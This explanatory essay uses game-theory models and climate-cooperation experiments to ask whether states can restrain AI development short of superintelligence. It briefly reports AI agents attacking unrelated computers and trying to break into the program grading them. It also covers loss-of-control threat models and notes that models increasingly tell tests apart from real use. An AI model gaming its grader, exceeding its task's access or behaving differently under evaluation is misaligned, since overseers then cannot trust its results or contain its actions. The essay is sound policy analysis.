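# Cooperation among states on AI safety: whether consensus and deterrence can restrain the last mover

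## Why one unrestrained state is a problem for all

International cooperation on AI safety is the effort by governments to limit dangers from artificial intelligence that no country can limit alone. Many researchers think the most serious of these dangers would come from systems far more capable than today's. Companies in the United States and China lead the work to build such systems. Governments could restrain these companies, but the most common objection is that their own country cannot stop because others will not.

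In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reported that Johnson had made the same argument in a television interview two days earlier. Democrats have made it too. Lawfare quoted Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America fell behind China on AI, it would "fall behind everywhere".

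The reply combines a prediction that the rival will go on whatever we do with a judgement that being overtaken would be worse than the danger of going on ourselves. A government could be right about only one of them.

### What restraint is for

Restraint means a state's decision not to develop AI beyond an agreed limit, for a period or until agreed conditions are met. A state can do this without switching anything off. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks can keep up. He explicitly does not ask companies to halt training, as Kumari (2026) noted in *AI slow down*. A government might cap the computing power used to build a new model, or forbid companies to let AI systems do the research on their own successors. Requiring companies to hold back a finished model for safety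 tests is a weaker measure because, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, a delayed release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratory.

The most important limit is one that would stop AI development somewhere short of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it is usually expected to stay ahead because of a feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and a small lead widens. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept for the sake of argument that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and examine what that would require. The jump in capability would have to be very fast, because rivals who saw a gradual one coming would keep pace or intervene. The new system would also have to undermine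 a nuclear power's ability to strike back. If AI spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states can probably stay roughly level. It is therefore disputable that the first state would keep its lead, but a government that merely suspects it would has a reason to race.

The other half of the problem is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. Developers may badly specify the goals they want a system to pursue. Even with a good specification, training may leave the system with different goals, and more power is useful for almost any goal. A small early sign came in the summer of 2026, when software agents that OpenAI had built attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them, according to an outside investigation recounted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets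 to set AI’s speed?*

Those agents were far from superintelligent. A system able to overwhelm the armies of great powers could also overwhelm the state that built it, and nothing would confine the damage to that state's territory. Katzke and Futerman add that the fast jump needed for a decisive lead would leave very little time to develop methods of control, but they do not quantify the risk. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. That is one insider's judgement, and nobody has a way to measure the risk.

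### Two games that look alike

States may need persuading to restrain themselves even if the danger threatens everyone, because they may face a collective-action problem. *Collective Action Problems*, a textbook chapter, explains that agents who each act rationally in their own interest can together produce an outcome that none of them wants. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic case in the seventeenth century, which Taylor restates in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*: everyone prefers the peace that mutual restraint would bring, but without a state no individual has an incentive to restrain himself. Hobbes's remedy was a government strong enough to make everybody keep the peace. States have no such government above them, and Barrett (1999) warns that without one they may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all. They are not about to create one for AI either. Johnson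 rejected the idea of a transnational regulator in remarks reported by Reuters.

Game theory offers two simple pictures of the race. In each, states A and B choose at the same time whether to hold back or to race. The numbers are illustrative, higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
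| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 12 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 10 each. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either state can gain 2 points by racing instead.

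Trust does not help, because if A were certain that B would hold back, A would gain even more by racing. Changing the payoffs would help. If any state that races loses 3 points, it gets 9 when it races alone and −2 when both race. Holding back would bring it 10 and 0 in those cases, so restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does. The difficulty is finding someone who can impose this penalty.

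Now change one thing in the original table. Suppose that a state racing alone has so high a chance of losing control, or of provoking a war, that the prize is worth 2 to it instead of 12. The result is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are Katzke and Futerman's. (Their printed table is a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first; here the row player's comes first, as is usual.) If a state expects its rival to hold back, it can expect 10 from holding back and 2 from racing. If it expects its rival to race, it can expect 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. The two equilibria are joint restraint and joint racing, and both states prefer joint restraint. Neither has to be bribed or punished into it, but each has to believe that the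 other will hold back.

If A believes B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice once p exceeds one ninth, about 11 percent. That threshold is very low only because being left behind is such a small loss in this table. But Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If that outcome is worth −40 instead of 0, A must be about 84 percent sure that B will hold back. This is still an assurance game, but now a modest doubt is enough to start a race.

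In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, so it builds, knowing that it may endanger everybody. If it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent, it would stop for the same reason.

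*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which fear of what competitors will do with their resources undermines investment in safety. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, attributes the same view to critics of a moratorium and uses a formal model of the race to argue that racing is not always the best choice. The disagreement is largely about what a government expects to gain from racing alone, which can change with the people in office. A president who calls fear of AI a "hoax", as Donald Trump did in September 2026 according to The New Indian Express, probably expects a large gain, whether or not that is correct.

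### The last mover

With more than two states, the question narrows to whether anything can restrain the last mover, the state still able and free to advance after the others have accepted restraint. A state can become the last mover in three ways.

The unrestrained state may be a holdout, which never joined the agreement. A holdout has broken no promise, so the others have to reward it for joining or penalize it for staying out. A member may also cheat in secret while the others keep holding back because they believe everyone else is, so they first have to detect the cheating. Or a member may leave openly, in which case the others know at once but have to act before it achieves what it left to do. Secret cheats and open leavers are both defectors, but an inspection system that catches cheating does nothing to stop a state from leaving openly.

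The last mover can be ahead in the race or behind it. American politicians nearly always picture it behind, with the United States pausing while China keeps going and takes the lead some months later. Observers elsewhere can see the leader as the state that will never stop. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) cited experts who think both sides of the American debate have the same purpose, to contain China and keep the United States on top.

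When a leader pauses, the follower has a chance to catch up. How much it can gain depends on how much of its progress is independent of the leader's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is about six or seven months behind American AI, and that it would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it could not follow so closely. ChinaTalk calls this close following "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and pick up ideas that leak. If the American front-runner slows down, they have less to draw on. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, but that this advantage could fail, for example if export controls collapse or if China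 pools its computing power while American companies cannot.

These estimates seriously weaken the claim that any slowdown hands China the lead, but they do much less to weaken the claim that a complete stop would. Any follower that keeps advancing will eventually overtake a leader that has stopped, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead is enough and getting no clear answer. She concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. A leader that thinks this way could itself become the last mover.

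### Consensus and deterrence

People who want an international consensus on AI may want a shared belief about the risk or a shared commitment to a rule. Smith wants shared belief, with sceptics and China properly scared. In the tables, this belief can lower the 12 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But neither state can infer from the shared belief what the other will do. Two governments can both be convinced that superintelligence is deadly and still race because each expects the other to.

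A shared rule can supply that missing confidence if there is some way to check compliance. But a government may sign a rule without believing in the danger, because it wants something else from the other parties. That government will still find racing alone as attractive as before. It is also hard for rivals to convince each other of the danger. When the experts in Qi's article hear an American executive warn about AI, they interpret the warning as a plan to keep China down.

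Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a state that cannot get enough advanced chips has little reason to begin a secret project that needs them. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a response that would reduce what the state gains from it. That response could be sanctions or, in the nuclear case, retaliation so severe that even victory would not be worth having.

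It is unusually hard to deter a state from building superintelligence by threatening punishment. If superintelligence is as powerful as the race to build it assumes, the winner could defeat even a nuclear deterrent and would hardly fear sanctions. A threat that other states can carry out only after the project succeeds may therefore have no deterrent effect. To be effective, penalties have to take effect while the last mover is still vulnerable.

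### Safety at the level of the least restrained

Some shared goods depend on the total that countries contribute, which is how most people think of cooperation. If nine countries out of ten cut their pollution, the air is much cleaner. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) compared this rule with two others. Under the weakest-link rule, everybody gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, and under the best-shot rule, everybody gets the largest. Dykes around an island follow the weakest-link rule, since the sea comes in over the lowest one. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives smallpox and polio as further examples. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* illustrates the best-shot rule with a missile system that diverts an asteroid, which saves everyone even if only one country builds it.

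In AI safety, Blomquist and colleagues treat joint work on safety standards as a sum and technical breakthroughs as a best shot, since one laboratory can make a breakthrough that all can use. Restraint is closest to the weakest link, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger people everywhere.

A treaty would work only if it included every state able to build superintelligence. Few states have the chips, data centres and expertise this would take, so the treaty could leave out most of the world's governments.

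The weakest-link rule overstates the case in one respect, because restraint by some states can still reduce the risk. Suppose that ten states each run a project with an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 65 percent. If nine states stop, it falls to 10 percent, which is far better but still appalling. The remaining state might also take more care without rivals close behind it. But if the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone, the nine abandoned projects may never have mattered much, and the world's safety depends on what the tenth state does.

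The incentives also differ from those on the island, where the owner of the lowest dyke saves some money but is flooded along with everyone else. A state that keeps developing AI alone may think it is about to win a lasting lead, and each rival that stops makes that lead easier to win.

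## When stopping is in a state's own interest

Suppose every rival has stopped and one state can still continue, with no treaty or threat to prevent it. Whether it gains by continuing depends on how dangerous it thinks the project is and how much it wants the prize.

### The odds at which going on stops paying

Let W be what the state gains if it builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, and let D be what it loses in a catastrophe. Both count from today's world, in which nobody has superintelligence. If p is the probability of catastrophe, going on is worth (1 − p)W − pD and stopping is worth 0. Stopping is better when pD is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

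p > W/(W + D)

For a government that thinks catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, D equals 9W and the threshold is W/(10W), or 10 percent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. When the probability of catastrophe is above the threshold, two equally matched states are in an assurance game, in which each does best to stop if the other stops. Below the threshold, each would continue even if the other stopped, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

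This formula leaves out the harm from losing the race, which politicians who oppose restraint talk about more than anything else. A state can't lose if its rival has stopped, whether it stops too or goes on alone. But if the rival races, losing does harm L, and two racing states each have an even chance of finishing first, then holding back is worth −(1 − p)L − pD and racing is worth (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD. Racing is better by (1 − p)(W + L)/2, so it is always the best reply to a racing rival, however terrible the catastrophe.

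L does affect how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Suppose W = 1, D = 9 and the risk is 20 percent, twice the threshold. If losing is as bad as winning is good (L = 1), the state needs to be 44 percent sure. If losing is as bad as catastrophe (L = 9), it needs to be 80 percent sure. But no value of L, however large, turns this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

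All this assumes that the first superintelligence determines everyone's fate, so that a second project adds no danger. If the runner-up's system could also escape control, the case for restraint is stronger. If each project carries its own 20 percent risk in the example with L = 1, holding back while the rival builds is worth −2.6. Building as well raises the chance of at least one catastrophe to 36 percent and is worth −3.24, so the state does better by stopping even if its rival does not. With L = 9, the state would still race.

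A pause meant to give safety research time to work could break down if the research succeeds. If the research cuts the risk from 20 percent to 5, the risk falls below the threshold for a state whose D is 9W, and that state would gain by going first. The higher risk had kept states waiting, so they would have to agree beforehand on how to resume, or have some other reason to keep waiting.

### A lead makes caution cheaper

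Real rivals are unequal, and so are the teams in the paper that began the formal study of AI races, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, teams can speed up by skimping on safety. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

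When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and causes a disaster four times out of five. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. A lead at least as large as e allows full safety. In effect, the leader is as cautious as it can be without giving the runner-up a reason to take more risk.

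Knowing how capable rivals are can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams that are bitter enemies, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 percent if neither knows its own capability or the other's. It rises to 67 percent if each knows both, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent.

In this model, a team scores 0 if there is a disaster and more than 0 if it loses to a mild rival, but at full enmity losing also scores 0. The model therefore leaves out governments that see each other as bitter enemies but would still rather lose than risk extinction.

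### When the leader stops and the follower does not

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) keeps the uneven contest but removes that limit, and concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Its assumptions deserve a close look because it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

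Each of two states either pauses, with a safety level s of 1, or races, with s = 0.85. A racing winner therefore has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The authors settled on 15 percent after comparing expert surveys, in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 percent but many researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of some comparable disaster. It is a defensible guess. Four other quantities describe the contest:

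- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage, written w here because W already has a meaning, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser of a safe race gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control, in units of the benefit of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, σ, blurs the link between having the greater capability and winning.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − w, and loss of control costs everybody C. If s₁ is a state's own safety level and s₂ is its rival's, the state expects

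(chance of winning) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (chance of losing) × [s₂(1 − w) − (1 − s₂)C]

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises as if its capability had increased by 1 − s, which is 0.15 here.

Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives two thresholds for each state. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both choose alike, and let b be (1 − s)/σ. A state should pause if its rival pauses once

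C ≥ w(1 − exp(−b))Q/(1 − s) − 1

and it should pause even if its rival races once

C ≥ sw(exp(b) − 1)Q/(1 − s) − 1

With σ = 0.1 and w = 1, b is 1.5. At parity, Q is 0.5 and the two thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. The table repeats the calculation for two larger gaps.

| Gap | Leader stops if follower stops | Leader stops regardless | Follower stops if leader stops | Follower stops regardless |
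|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | any C | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

At parity, both states race if C is below 1.59, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.59 and 8.86, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. This is an assurance game, which they call Trust. If C is above 8.86, both states stop without having to trust each other, which they call Safe Harmony.

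With a gap of 0.2, however, the leader stops once C passes 1.35, whatever the follower does, while the follower stops only once C reaches 3.56. Between those values, the follower continues after the leader has stopped, which makes it the last mover. This outcome is called Subversion.

The leader has less reason to race than the follower because it is likely to win even if it pauses. A leader that pauses while the follower races still wins 62 percent of the time, because its head start of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 boost the follower gets from racing. The follower has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it races alone. Tripling its chances is worth a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, unless the disaster would be extremely severe.

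A clear lead therefore makes restraint harder if the states trust each other, but easier if they don't. With trust, two equal states can sustain a joint pause once C, how much they fear loss of control, reaches 1.59, whereas a follower 0.2 behind needs a C more than twice as high. Without trust, equal states need a C of 8.86, but at a gap of 0.2 both stop from 3.56 because the leader's restraint no longer depends on the follower's. Nobody has worked out how many months of lead correspond to 0.2, so the model cannot be used to tell which of these situations the United States and China are in.

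The thresholds also change considerably with the inputs. Doubling σ lowers the parity figures from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91. If racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15, the lower threshold rises to 2.93. The model ties speed to danger, so a racer taking a third of the risk also gets a third of the boost. Without that link, the threshold would rise much further.

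### Whether somebody has to win

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, even when both pause. At parity each pausing state has a 50 percent chance of getting superintelligence, and at a gap of 0.2 the leader has an 88 percent chance. A "pause" in their model is therefore careful development, not a moratorium. This makes the follower's choice look less reckless, since pausing at a gap of 0.2 gives it an 88 percent chance of subordination.

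Suppose instead that a joint pause leaves the world as it is, and that each government rates this halfway between a safe win and a safe loss, at 0.5. A state that continues alone is then sure to finish first and expects 0.85 − 0.15C, so it should join its rival in stopping once C passes 2.33. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the gap, and it is lower than the follower's threshold was before. But a state that stops while its rival races is now certain to lose the race, so it always does better by racing too. There is no longer any case in which the leader should stop regardless of what the follower does.

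Katzke and Futerman have this kind of stop in mind when they call the race a trust dilemma. The states they describe dread subjection to an adversary as much as human extinction. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test. On Roussel and colleagues' scale with w = 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and loss of control −C, so C is 0 for these states. Even so, a state that mainly wants to survive may value its present security almost as much as victory, say at 0.9. It would then rather hold back with its rival than go on alone, which is worth 0.85 to it. If somebody must win, the same state races, because joint caution at parity gives it only a 50 percent chance of safety, while racing against a careful rival gives it about 69 percent.

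Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) rule out a real stop in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, exactly one of two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk, even if the careful country wins.

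Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances. If only one accelerates, the careful country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and the countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what the authors call a coordination game, which has the structure of the assurance game. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If c is 2, both countries accelerate and expect 4 each, although joint caution would have brought them 6. If c is 3, accelerating alone brings 5.4, and a country that trusts its rival is better off staying careful.

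The benefit of accelerating depends on how much better it is to come first than second. If AGI spreads quickly and the second country gets 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating alone shrinks to 0.6, and a small risk is enough to outweigh it. The paper accepts that coming second could even be better, since a follower can learn from the leader's efforts.

They also let the contest run over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, joint caution is stable when

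((1 − n)/n) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < K − F

Here n is the chance that a round passes without AGI, K is each country's return in such a round if both are careful, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With c = 2 and n = 0.9, K has to exceed F by only about 0.04 per round. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in the next round (n = 0.5), K has to exceed F by 0.4.

But accelerating is often more profitable, because faster development brings products to market sooner. Restraint can then fail even where the single-round game favours it. With c = 3 and n = 0.9, an extra return of 0.07 per round from accelerating alone is enough to make it fail. A government that fears AGI enough to forgo the final prize may still accelerate for the yearly profits.

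The threat of punishment can sometimes keep both countries careful. In a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay careful until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. Suppose c is 2, and each round without AGI returns 1 to each country if both are careful, 1.5 to one that accelerates alone, and 0.8 to each if both accelerate. Joint caution then fails without the threat, but holds with it as long as the chance of AGI in the next round is below about 80 percent. Above that, a country that accelerates expects the race to end before the punishment does it much harm. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance constant, though they note that it may grow as knowledge accumulates. If it does, the threat weakens as AGI comes closer.

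In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. He begins with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once he includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Like Abraham and colleagues, he starts from a prisoner's dilemma and needs a large shared danger to get out of it.

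Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large shared danger does not restrain states that are already racing. In his model, each of two states decides whether to deploy AGI before the other. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V with probability π. With probability 1 − π, the system causes a catastrophe and both states lose D. In a winner-takes-all race, the other state gets no prize and runs the same risk of catastrophe. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same for the leader and the follower, and it cancels out when a state compares the two positions. The state prefers to deploy first whenever V is greater than I/π.

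Let I be 1, π be 0.8 and D be 20. A state would rather be first if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because states there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens this region. If D doubles to 40, the upper limit rises to 11.25 while the lower limit stays at 1.25.

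The mathematics is correct, but the comparison leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. Inside the suicide region a state expects to lose by deploying, so it would do better to hold back if its rival did. With I at zero, the upper limit is the W/(W + D) threshold in another form. Tan's suicide region is an assurance game whose players have already settled on racing. He acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues study states that can still choose whether to race, while he takes the opponent's acceleration as given.

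Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing itself makes opponents more likely to race. A government that treats its rival's advance as inevitable may therefore be helping to cause it. This does not refute Tan, since two states that each expect the other to deploy will still deploy. But it means their expectations can change, and a slowdown the rival can see might change them.

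### The beliefs that governments act on

None of these models includes an estimate of how large the danger is. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is only part of it. A project expected to defeat every rival also gives those rivals a reason to attack its data centres and chip plants before it is finished. If loss of control has a 5 percent probability and a comparably ruinous war has 10 percent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9), or 14.5 percent. A government that would accept a risk of up to 10 percent would proceed if it considered only loss of control, but would stop if it also considered war.

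They also doubt the value of winning, at least for a democracy. The few people in command of a superintelligence would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. If the purpose of the race is to protect liberal democracy, a victory that may destroy it is worth less. With a smaller W, a smaller risk is enough to justify stopping. A leader who expects to be one of the people in command may see it differently.

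Katzke and Futerman add that verification need not be perfect, because in an assurance game a state never needs to be certain that others will cooperate. They expect the required confidence to be low, but in the example with L = 9 it was 80 percent for a state that dreads falling behind as much as extinction, so such a state would still need fairly reliable inspections.

In most of the models, both governments also estimate the same risk. Suppose instead that one puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, with D equal to 9W for both. The worried government would stop if the other did, but the sceptical one is below its threshold of 10 percent and races whatever the other does. The worried government can work this out, and since racing is the best reply to racing, it races too, despite the risk it sees. Two worried governments will also race if each mistakes the other for a sceptic.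 Abraham and colleagues therefore call for common knowledge of the risks, which means that each side knows the danger and also knows that the other side knows it.

Fear of catastrophe can also give states a reason to race if they disagree about whose system is safer. Tan lets each state think that its own safety work is better than its rival's, though they can't both be right. If a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, deploying first seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With D at 20, that reduction is worth 2, more than the cost of 1, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with D. He finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies, several of whom have justified entering the race by citing their rivals' carelessness.

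The premium exists only if the rival would otherwise deploy. If the rival has really stopped, a state that worries about catastrophe has no careless competitor to preempt, and again faces only the choice between continuing and stopping.

Even a government with a sound estimate of the risk may not act on it. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, but they point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. Such a president would in effect use a smaller D than the country should. They also argue that fear of losing control is growing around the world, which would bring a moratorium closer. Average opinion matters little for the last mover, however, because every state still able to build superintelligence has to be above its own threshold, and in their model the state that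 is behind needs the most convincing.

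## How the number of participating states changes a holdout's choice

If every state able to build superintelligence feared it enough, each would stop without outside pressure. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when avoiding a catastrophe is worth far more than it costs, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country that breaks the agreement brings the disaster on itself. But this works only if countries know roughly where the danger begins.

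### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the idea on 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each to put in a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pot fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

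When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than pledged. When the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold.

Cooperation failed when the threshold itself was uncertain. In 20 further groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. Players in these groups pledged nearly 160 chips in total and gave fewer than 80. Sixteen groups gave so little that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80 percent chance of losing, and all four lost.

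Players have less reason to contribute when the threshold is random. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have already promised 135 chips, a player who holds back one of the last 15 saves at most €1 and loses €15. If the threshold is random, the group is fully safe only if it gives 200. A player who then holds back one expensive chip saves €1, but gives up a return of €0.05 and raises the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average. The player is €0.80 better off, although the missing chip was worth €2 to the group. Every player has the same reason to hold back, so the group gives too little to be safe.

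If the threshold lies in a range of R chips, each missing chip adds 1/R to the chance of disaster. Holding back a chip costs the player €(15/R + 0.05), which is more than the €1 saved only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four groups in ten gave enough to avoid the loss for certain, and the rest had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With a threshold between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss.

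An uncertain threshold for catastrophe still has some effect on contributions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), groups gave 49 chips on average when there was no threshold, 77 when it was uncertain and 151 when it was known. The extra 28 chips under uncertainty help if each chip does some good, but they did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

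These students each made one decision, whereas governments can watch each other for years and learn more about the danger over time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore ran a ten-round game with 240 participants in groups of six. Some groups knew that they needed $120, while the others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Ninety percent of the groups that knew the threshold raised $120, compared with 30 percent of those that didn't. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 barely helped. A warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions sharply, and 70 percent of the groups that received it reached $120, but only 20 percent gave the $132 that would have guaranteed reaching the threshold.

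The effect of uncertainty also depends on how much restraint costs. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell with 750 participants, found that uncertainty lowered contributions when meeting the average threshold took three quarters of the players' money, but not when it took half.

For AI, the threshold is the level of capability at which people lose control. If capability can rise in a hundred equal steps and control is equally likely to fail at any of them, the first step carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that would gain 1 from that step and lose 50 in a catastrophe takes it, because its expected loss is only 0.5. Ten states that would each lose 50 have a combined expected loss of 5. If they all knew instead that control would fail at the sixtieth step, none of them would take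 that step.

The experiments make cooperation on AI look easier than it is in one respect. Players' contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a mean one, whereas restraint on AI is closer to the weakest-link rule, under which the outcome depends on the least restrained state. Governments can set a clear limit of their own, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. That would settle who has crossed it, but a state that slightly exceeds the cap will probably come to no harm as a result, so the other parties have to impose a penalty themselves.

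### How far beliefs about the risk agree

The experiments suggest that warnings help only when they are precise, and measurements of AI are getting less precise in an important respect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often tell tests apart from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

Their report is nevertheless the best evidence of international agreement about the science. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States did not nominate anyone, although the first edition had named its Commerce Department. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments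 that supported it.

The most important question here is how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and experts disagree about it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the report's caution that opinions on this vary widely. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for modern machine learning, think AI could end humanity. The third, Yann LeCun, dismisses the idea. Researchers increasingly agree on what to study, however. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes methods for assessing the risk of losing control, which people can support whether they put that risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

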